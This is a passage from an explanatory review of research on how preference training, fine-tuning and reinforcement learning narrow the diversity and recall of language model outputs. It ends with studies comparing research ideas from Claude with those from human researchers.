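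Any positive w makes the power larger than 1, so common answers become more common. If two answers are equally good and one starts out twice as likely as the other, a power of 3 makes it eight times as likely. Between equally good answers, the bias always favours the more conventional one.

To test for the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated w was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were at least 1.42 to 1 (a 59% chance).

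That is almost the preference in the 60/40 example, and with β at 0.1 it would multiply the more typical answer's odds by about 33. But this doesn't amount to mode collapse, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the team measured typicality as an average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a w of 0.57 per token becomes 0.57/200 in the formula, and the power at β = 0.1 is about 1.03 instead of 6.7. A factor of 33 is small here because the starting probability of each answer is the product of 200 token probabilities, and two such products often differ by far more. The data support a real push towards typical text, but they don't show that it is strong enough to narrow the range of long answers to only a few.

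Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The comparison didn't control for clarity or organization, so the more typical answers may have been clearer or better organized, and raters would have had good reason to prefer them.

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one, and another mixed human and automatic judgments, so not all of these results are evidence of human preferences.

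The team's remedy doesn't require retraining the model. The user asks for five answers, each with its probability, instead of one. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a range of answers is a varied set.

The new prompt worked quite well on a range of 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request. The team also asked 40 simple questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. The new prompt produced more of the possible right answers, and nearly all the answers were still correct.

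An ordinary request for a list gets some of the same benefit. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the effect came from the list. Suggesting an explanation for a measurement might be more like writing a joke than a story, since each answer is short, but the team didn't test research questions.

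The stated probabilities are an unreliable guide to what the model would answer if asked repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests several ways to correct this mismatch and still concludes that the models cannot do such sampling. One prompt told the model that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asked it to match the target distribution. Others gave 20 examples that followed the target distribution or had the model work through a random draw step by step. A researcher should therefore use the whole list from one reply, and not expect answers from separate chats to match the model's stated percentages.

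### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training can narrow a model's answers even without biased raters, because the usual objective often has a narrow best solution whatever the source of the rewards. With β, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. Better data or longer training can't help if the objective's best solution is itself narrow.

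They also consider answers with exactly equal rewards, as when a program gives every correct solution a 1. The exponential factor then cancels, so for any β, the final odds between two correct answers, such as a common one and an unusual one, are the same as the starting odds.

When all right answers earn equal rewards, training removes wrong answers without changing the relative proportions of the right ones. A varied starting model should therefore stay varied, so GX-Chen and colleagues seem to go too far in counting equal rewards as a cause of narrow results. Their result does show that such training can't fix a starting model that already rarely gives some good answers.

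Their remedy is to raise the reward of the rarer good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. Suppose two good answers have starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 0.1. The rarer one needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, about 0.22. The team reports more diversity without a loss of quality in both language models and models that design molecules. But a developer has to choose a threshold for "good", and the rarest texts above it get the largest bonuses. If the reward model overrates one of these texts, the method will train the model to produce it more often.

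Researchers also disagree about the choice of divergence. Many blame the usual form, reverse KL, for the narrowing because it penalizes a model little for dropping answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see other forms as a neglected remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the optimal model can give varied or narrow answers under either reverse KL or its main alternative, and that β and the rewards matter more than which of the two is used.

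### A self-reinforcing path

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) look at how a model changes during training, at first ignoring the penalty. A model produces common answers more often than rare ones, so common answers receive more of the updates. If two answers are equally good, the more common one gains probability faster and becomes even more common.

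In their simplified model, each answer has one adjustable score, and training raises that score at a rate equal to

the answer's probability × (its reward − the current average reward)

For example, suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 20%, and both are correct and earn a reward of 1. The other 50% are wrong answers, which earn 0 and are treated here as a single answer. Once training under this rule has cut wrong answers to 1%, the model gives A 82% of the time and B 17%. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula also leaves 1% wrong answers when β is about 0.22, but it keeps A and B in their starting ratio, so they end at 59% and 40%.

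Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards, but their equation doesn't quite support this. If every answer has the same reward, each reward equals the average and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the shift from B to A also slows down as the wrong answers disappear. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without a penalty, every way of dividing probability among the correct answers gives the same maximum reward. A narrow result therefore comes from the path that training takes, not from a higher reward.

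An undated forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes this narrowing to the way training updates a model. It argues that under a common method, a small difference in reward can eventually make the model almost certain to pick one option, whereas a different update rule would settle on a mixture of options.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in a batch of attempts. They tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using puzzles where a program can list every valid answer. Output recall rose from 16% to 44% for causal diagrams, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions.

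These large gains show that the design of the reward can greatly affect output recall. But the method depends on counting how often the same answer appears, which is easy for a diagram and hard for a literature review, because no two texts are identical.

### What would separate the explanations

The accounts overlap. Zhang and colleagues explain where a reward gap between equally good answers could come from, and Slocum, GX-Chen and their colleagues explain how the training objective enlarges it. All three papers use the same formula for the best solution. The accounts conflict over what happens when two answers have equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues predict that the odds of one answer over the other stay stable, while Sinha and colleagues predict that they grow.

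Small experiments by the two teams gave different results. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation, training did not change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, with the same reward for both, and added a bonus for variety. If the bonus had kept all 42 paths equally likely, A would have appeared about 83% of the time, but it appeared nearly 100% of the time. The bonus may have been too weak to have much effect during the run, or the training method may not closely follow the idealized formula.

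*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another reason why results in practice could be worse than the formula predicts. The ideal result would drop the invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their original proportions, but a real model may have no parameter setting that does exactly this. With a small β, training then favours the setting that most reliably produces valid answers, which may be one that repeats a few safe answers.

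A better test would be to train copies of one language model on questions with several equally rewarded answers, using a different value of β for each copy, and save each copy at intervals. If the relative odds of those answers settle near their starting values, GX-Chen and colleagues are right about this case. If the gap between the answers keeps widening, the course of training matters more. To test the role of familiarity, a developer could subtract an estimate of the typicality bonus from the reward and see how much variety returns.

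Both teams' remedies give rare good answers a higher reward. This should help under either account, so the remedies' success can't show which account is correct.

The equal-reward case arises mainly when a program checks the answers, so if training narrows a model there too, human feedback can't be the only cause. Replacing raters with a program would remove the effect of their taste for familiar text, but not the rest of the mechanism that narrows the answers.

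### From sameness to omission

The discussion so far has been about differences between answers, but the specialists complain about what is missing from a single answer. A literature review can list many points at once. If a review should include ten lines of evidence and a model always writes the same review with all ten, its output diversity is close to zero, but each reader gets a complete account. The example with ten attempts gave a poor result because each attempt contained only one point.

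Preference training can cause omissions only if raters prefer reviews that leave things out, or at least the reward model scores such reviews higher. Suppose, for example, that the starting model mentions one detail from the cuprate study, the kinks in the speed of ultrasound, in 20% of its reviews. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the reviews are otherwise equally good.

| Raters who prefer the review with the detail | Reviews that mention it after training |
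|---|---|
| 45% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 55% | 65% |

If raters slightly dislike the detail, preference training almost eliminates it, and if they slightly like it, training makes it common. If they are indifferent, training doesn't change how often it appears, and the omission comes from an earlier stage. The theory therefore predicts that preference training will exaggerate raters' preferences about detail, but not whether they like or dislike it.

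The typicality bias gives some reason to expect raters to dislike specific answers. Names of rare compounds and specific measurements are hard to predict, so they lower a text's average probability, and a rater who favours predictable text would tend to mark it down. But in reply to a physicist's detailed question, a technical sentence may be more predictable than a vague one. Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable the answers were, but not how specific they were.

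### Who does the rating

A common complaint is that non-specialist raters reward accessible overviews because they can't judge anything deeper. This is plausible, since a rater who has never heard of the ultrasound experiments can't tell whether mentioning them shows expertise or is a digression. But it is a claim about how raters behave, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Suppose that 20% of raters are specialists who always choose the detailed answer, and the other 80% always choose the general one. As in the earlier 80/20 example, with β at 0.1 the detailed answer almost never appears after training. Now suppose the specialists choose as before, but the other 80% are indifferent and choose at random. Half of them pick the detailed answer, so its total share is 40% + 20% = 60%, and after training it appears 98% of the time.

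In this example, raters as a whole favor the general answer only if the non-specialists prefer it more than 62.5% of the time, so a mild preference for accessible text would not outweigh the specialists. If none of the raters were specialists, any preference for accessible text would be enough for the general answer to win.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare specialists with other raters, so their results can't show which side of that line real raters fall on. The studies in which specialists graded syntheses can't show this either, though OpenScholar's graders tended to favour coverage. If the people who rate answers for AI companies have similar tastes, preference training should push models towards more coverage.

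The raters may also be language models. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a developer who trains on that dataset passes on GPT-4's preferences. Hiring specialists would make no difference unless they replaced GPT-4 as the rater.

To test directly whether raters' lack of expertise explains shallow reviews, researchers could show specialists and non-specialists the same pairs of answers, one general and one specific, matched for length and correctness. If both groups chose the specific answer about equally often, lack of expertise would be a poor explanation. If the non-specialists clearly preferred the general answer, researchers could then train two copies of a model, one on each group's choices. Specialists would grade reviews from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one.

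## Diversity and recall measured before and after post-training

In theory, preference training makes a model's answers less varied. Most of the direct evidence comes from small open models, because the companies behind the leading assistants do not publish copies of their models from before and after that training.

### RLHF compared with fine-tuning

The best-known early comparison is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. They compared models fine-tuned only on examples with models that then also went through RLHF, and measured three kinds of diversity. Lexical diversity is the number of different words and short phrases in a set of answers, relative to the number expected for text of that length. Semantic diversity is the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers, estimated from their embeddings.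 For logical diversity, a separate model judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A model that keeps rewording the same point can have high lexical diversity but almost no semantic diversity.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes earlier research in which RLHF made summaries less diverse, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts. But RLHF made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following, which is closer to answering a researcher's question. Work published after that research, such as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cites the loss of diversity as a general result.

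Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF models did better than fine-tuned ones on prompts unlike those in their training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, also reports that RLHF models handle new prompts well. A developer who skipped RLHF to keep more variety would therefore lose some of the ability to handle unfamiliar prompts.

### Which stage narrows the answers most

Ai2 publishes copies of its open model Olmo 3 from every stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested social questions.

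Olmo 3's two main lines are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
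| After fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

In Think, nearly all of the loss of diversity came from fine-tuning. In Instruct, preference training removed over a third of the diversity left after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still accounted for more than half of the total loss.

The Instruct column also leaves out an intermediate step. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so diversity first fell to 38% and then rose to 62%. The examples used for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when a model loses its diversity. This is plausible, but a comparison of two model lines that differ in several ways can't establish it. The first stage also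 has the most diversity to remove, which may be why preference training changed Think's diversity so little.

These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct, and the final stage used rewards from checkable tasks. The fine-tuning stage may also pass on effects of preference training indirectly, because DeepSeek's developers had used preference reward models to train R1.

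On story prompts, Think's outputs became more varied in wording (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). A user who reads several of these stories may not notice at first how similar they are. A language model acting as judge still preferred them to the base model's stories over 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. This lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers but did not restore diversity.

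### Lost errors and lost answers

Losing some of this diversity was desirable, because a base model makes many mistakes and wrong answers can differ in many ways. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers. The remaining share was 83% for a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% for two sets of programming problems.

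Karouzos and colleagues also cite a more favourable result from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-trained models keep more diversity among high-quality answers. Diversity among good answers is the better measure for a researcher, but it is much harder to obtain for research questions because no program can pick out the good answers.

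### Fine-tuning can err in either direction

Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people rather than with base models. They used what they call a collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time, so a model that always chooses the same option has a ratio of 2. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied than people's.

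Researchers tested four small assistants from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on three large opinion surveys, prompting each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the assistants initially had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real responses. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the median further from 1. For the model that had started near 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

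On programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more in structure than those of human programmers, while the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four models closer to the human level of variety.

So fine-tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. It teaches the model to imitate its examples, including their variety, and examples from thousands of people vary more than examples from two language models. For research ideas, a developer could collect suggestions from many specialists. However, a model exactly as varied as those specialists would still usually give the popular suggestions.

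### Reinforcement learning without human raters

Ai2 also trained versions of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning or preference training. On average, these versions kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity. But they solved only 50–61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, so they are not a practical alternative.

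The method can still narrow a model's reasoning. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on problems with checkable answers and tested copies saved during training. The lexical, semantic and logical diversity of its solutions fell steadily, and the solutions settled into recurring patterns, usually two to four per problem. The effect was stronger for problems the model had trained on, 45% of which ended up with at most two patterns, compared with 22% of new problems.

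The two results may differ because the Qwen experiment measured whole solutions, including the reasoning, on the training problems. It also counted wrong solutions, so part of the decline may come from the model making fewer errors. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether training changes the balance between equally rewarded answers, on which GX-Chen's and Sinha's teams disagree. But it shows that training can make a model's reasoning more uniform without human raters.

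### Asking for the missing view

A user can ask by name for a view that a model has stopped offering by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether such requests still work after one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then instructed each model to answer according to one value or the other.

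Before fine-tuning, the models could argue for either side. Early in fine-tuning, they began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt did not ask for a particular view. As training continued, they increasingly chose it even when told to take the opposite side. RLHF on Llama-3.1 and direct preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini had the same two effects, and both models lost more of their ability to argue either side when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The models lost this ability later in training when they answered in their own words instead of choosing an option.

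The models mostly failed to recognise which answer fitted the requested view, rather than recognising it and refusing to give it. The team then briefly trained the Llama models to match answers to values. The models' ability to follow either instruction recovered from almost nothing to over 90%, while their default view stayed much the same. Some of the recovery may reflect practice, since the training and test prompts had similar wording. Still, such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing view hard to reach but had not erased it.

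Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided and do not present it as a model of commercial post-training. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini, and the model could still take either side at the start of the experiment. Ordinary post-training therefore does not seem to have destroyed the ability to switch sides, at least on everyday questions with two supplied answers. This is mildly encouraging for a physicist who wants the case for an unpopular theory of superconductivity, but the experiment does not help a researcher who doesn't know which view is missing.

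### Similarity within and between finished models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested only finished models. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chats to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They scored the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

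Answers from different models were almost as similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. Two of the Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. A researcher who asks several assistants for ideas may get less variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so comparing them with unrelated texts, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, yet such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8.

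In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

Diversity is easier to judge by counting ideas directly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics would probably show more variety.

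People also like the river metaphor, and neither team has human responses to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Another prompt asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. This made the embeddings much more varied, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Asking for originality may make the most common idea less dominant without adding many new ones.

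Neither study tested the models before post-training, so they can't show whether RLHF causes the sameness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies may train on similar data or on text written by other models.

One study compared automatic scores with 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found a problem with the reward models that RLHF depends on. Reward models agreed less well with people on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Training magnifies even small errors in these scores.

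### Factual claims compared with a web search

For a literature aid, variety of facts matters more than variety of metaphors. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

Their measure is the effective number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, it scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it scores about 1.2. The team adjusted the samples so that a model could not raise its score simply by producing more text.

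Diversity increased with newer versions in every model family except Qwen. The best model, GPT-5, had an average diversity of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on the same topics. Without retrieval, the models averaged about 940, and giving them passages from the top 20 search results added about 660. Retrieval helped most on topics from countries for which the search results were more varied, which agrees with other evidence that the choice of sources matters.

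Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, which is surprising because Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more lesser-known papers. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models write less varied claims about a topic because they memorize more. Another possibility is that smaller models make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because the measure of variety counts false claims as much as true ones.

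The comparison also somewhat favors Google, because 40 pages usually have many different authors. It doesn't cover specialist subjects, since the team chose well-documented topics such as democracy and the Berlin Wall and excluded those without a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. The gap between models and search could be larger for a narrow research topic, or smaller if few pages discuss the topic.

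### Output recall

To measure output recall, a tester needs a reference set of texts or answers to compare with the model's output.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, used large samples of human writing as the reference. In one test they converted 4,000 texts from the web and 4,000 from a model into embeddings. They counted a human text as covered if it was at least as close to one of the model's texts as that model text was to its fourth-nearest neighbour among the model's own texts. Recall is the share of human texts covered, and precision is the share of model texts covered when the roles are reversed.

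For models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, the chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than the base models. This is the clearest early evidence that post-training reduces output recall, but it compares only the start and end of the process, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning. Some of the lost recall also doesn't matter to users, because developers don't want an assistant to reproduce the whole range of writing on the web, including spam.

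In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) gave ten models prompts with many valid answers, such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist, and compared the people named with Wikipedia's lists. All ten models together named only 2% to 24% of the people on a list, depending on the profession. When given the same prompt ten times, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. The low end is about what one would expect from a model that has ten valid answers available and gives the same one 91% of the time.

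The models also repeated themselves in mathematics. In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200.

Part of this is reasonable, since most people on Wikipedia's list of chemists are not well known, and a teacher asked for one proof would probably choose Euclid's too. Kirsten and colleagues did not test how many names people would produce.

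Asking for more helped every model tested. The team asked for several answers at once, asked for alternatives in follow-up messages, and told the model which names to avoid. With ten answers in each case, all three methods produced more valid names than ten separate attempts at the original prompt. But when the team kept asking, 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, usually because the model repeated one it should have avoided. Some models also began to give wrong answers, including Qwen 2.5, for which 71% of the names were invalid.

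A specialist can use the same approach by listing the explanations they already know and asking for others, provided they check the new ones carefully. The gains show that the models could produce more names than they first listed. But the study doesn't identify which stage of training made those names rare, because it included no versions of the models from before post-training.

### Factual recall

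Training that narrows a model's answers can improve its recall of facts. If a question has one right answer and the model spreads its guesses over several, the training can move probability to the right one.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, showed this with three open assistants of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The assistants answered trivia questions immediately, without consulting documents or writing out their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, an answer earned a reward only if another model judged it correct. The team removed test questions about facts in the training set. The table shows the three assistants' average accuracy.

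| Question set | Before | Fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 25.8% | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

The test facts were not in the training set, so the assistants must already have stored most of the facts they learned to state. With 256 attempts per question, the versions from before reinforcement learning could usually find the same answers. The training made those answers come up on the first or second attempt.

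The improvement depended on how often the right answer had appeared before training. Of the questions an assistant had first got wrong, training fixed about 84% when the right answer had appeared in more than half of 128 earlier attempts, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared. Training did not help on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that the assistants almost never answered correctly. Two of the three assistants did slightly worse on it, by less than one percentage point. An obscure measurement from a single paper is probably more like a SimpleQA question than a TriviaQA one.

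Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers also helps it recall stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning.

None of this tests the effect of human preferences on factual recall. The preference training in the table aimed at correct answers, whereas ordinary RLHF also rewards tone, clarity and caution. Earlier work did report some drawbacks. *RLHF Deciphered* describes a loss of other abilities, known as the alignment tax, which developers substantially reduced by mixing text prediction back into RLHF. It also warns that RLHF can harm a model's calibration, so that the probabilities it assigns to its answers no longer match how often they are right. Such a model may recall as many facts as before but assign too high a probability to its wrong answers.

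### How much of this is due to RLHF

Preference training can narrow a model's answers. It did so for summaries in 2023 and for one line of Olmo 3, and Dierking and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. But there is much less evidence that RLHF is the main cause of sameness in today's assistants. Fine-tuning removed more diversity than preference training in both lines of Olmo 3, and reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model's solutions more alike without any raters.

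The results on metaphors, factual claims and lists of chemists come from tests of finished assistants, so they could equally reflect RLHF, fine-tuning, or a preference for famous examples that the base model already learned from its training text. People still often cite such results against RLHF. The best experiment on factual recall shows that one kind of reinforcement learning improves it, and the evidence that RLHF makes models forget facts is weak.

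None of these experiments used specialist literature. Olmo 3 would allow a direct test, because anyone can download the versions from before and after preference training. A researcher could give both versions the same papers on the cuprates, ask each many times for the evidence of a quantum critical point, and count how often each of the panel's ten lines of evidence appears. If the ultrasound results appeared regularly before preference training and rarely afterwards, preference training would be the cause of the omission. If they were already missing, the cause would be fine-tuning, the base model, or how well a model of that size reads physics papers.

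## Experiments on research ideas from language models

When a researcher asks a language model for ideas, the quality of the best suggestion and the variety among the suggestions both matter. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Most experiments measure only quality, usually by having specialists score written proposals one at a time.

### Blind review of human and model ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of research ideas from language models and from people. They recruited 49 researchers who work on language technology, most of them PhD students, to write one proposal each. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy, coding or social bias. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and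 the five best ideas earned a further $1,000.

The competing ideas came from a system built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it collected up to 120 related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas. The team discarded any idea that was too similar to an earlier one, which left about 200 per topic. Claude compared these in pairs over five rounds, and the study used the ideas with the most wins. Si chose a second set by hand from the same pool.

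A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

| Average score | Human ideas | Model ideas, chosen by Claude | Model ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
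| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three of the team's statistical tests. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So even in 2024, specialists did not find a model's selected ideas more familiar than their colleagues' ideas, contrary to what the complaint about general answers would suggest.

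The human ideas were not the writers' best, however. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea only after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, close to the middle. Claude picked the model's entries from a pool of about 200, but this selection probably gave them little advantage. When Claude had to tell the proposals that reviewers scored highest from those they scored lowest, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's proposals were also about 30% longer than the human ones, which may have made them look better thought out.

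The reviewers often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would put near the top or bottom, they were right 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers can see results. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement and novelty but had almost no relation to how feasible they thought the idea was.

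A novelty score also depends on what the reviewer has read. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. A reviewer who did not know those papers might have given the same idea a high score.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn these proposals into finished projects. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topics, without being told whether it came from a person (19 ideas) or the model (24 ideas). They had three months and spent about 100 hours on average building the method, running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code blind.

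| Average score | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, result | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure when judged as proposals, but lower on every measure once the projects were finished. The finding about finished projects is less secure, because none of those differences is significant if each idea counts as one data point. The evidence is firm that the model's ideas lost significantly more points than the human ones between the two stages, on all four measures.

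Some of that loss may be regression to the mean. The 24 model ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, compared with about 5.5 for the model ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If these differences were pure chance, the gap between the two groups should narrow by about 0.8 points in a second round of reviews. The model ideas actually lost 1.8 points more than the human ones, so most of the drop needs another explanation.

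This is partly because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and many gave it the benefit of the doubt. One reviewer thought that a model's idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but added that the method might not work at all. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked. One gave a low score to a method for making a model's replies more empathetic because it did little better than asking the model to show empathy.

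Experiments also exposed faults that nobody had noticed in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or a need for heavy computation. Reviewers had also praised some of the model's plans for steps that were impractical. One plan called for native speakers of several languages to rate a system's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for lacking human ratings. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. When the team excluded those six, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

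The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not change how original an idea is. Reviewers spent 53 minutes on each finished project and 32 on each proposal, so they may have had more time to recognize earlier work. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas look less original.

Si and colleagues found little correlation between an idea's score as a proposal and its score as a project, which is the result that matters most to someone choosing among a model's suggestions. Among the model's ideas, those that most excited the proposal reviewers even tended to excite the project reviewers less.

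These results apply to one model from 2024 and to a kind of research that needs little equipment. In a field where testing an idea takes years, a bad idea would waste much more than 100 hours.

### Planning a project that someone else conceived

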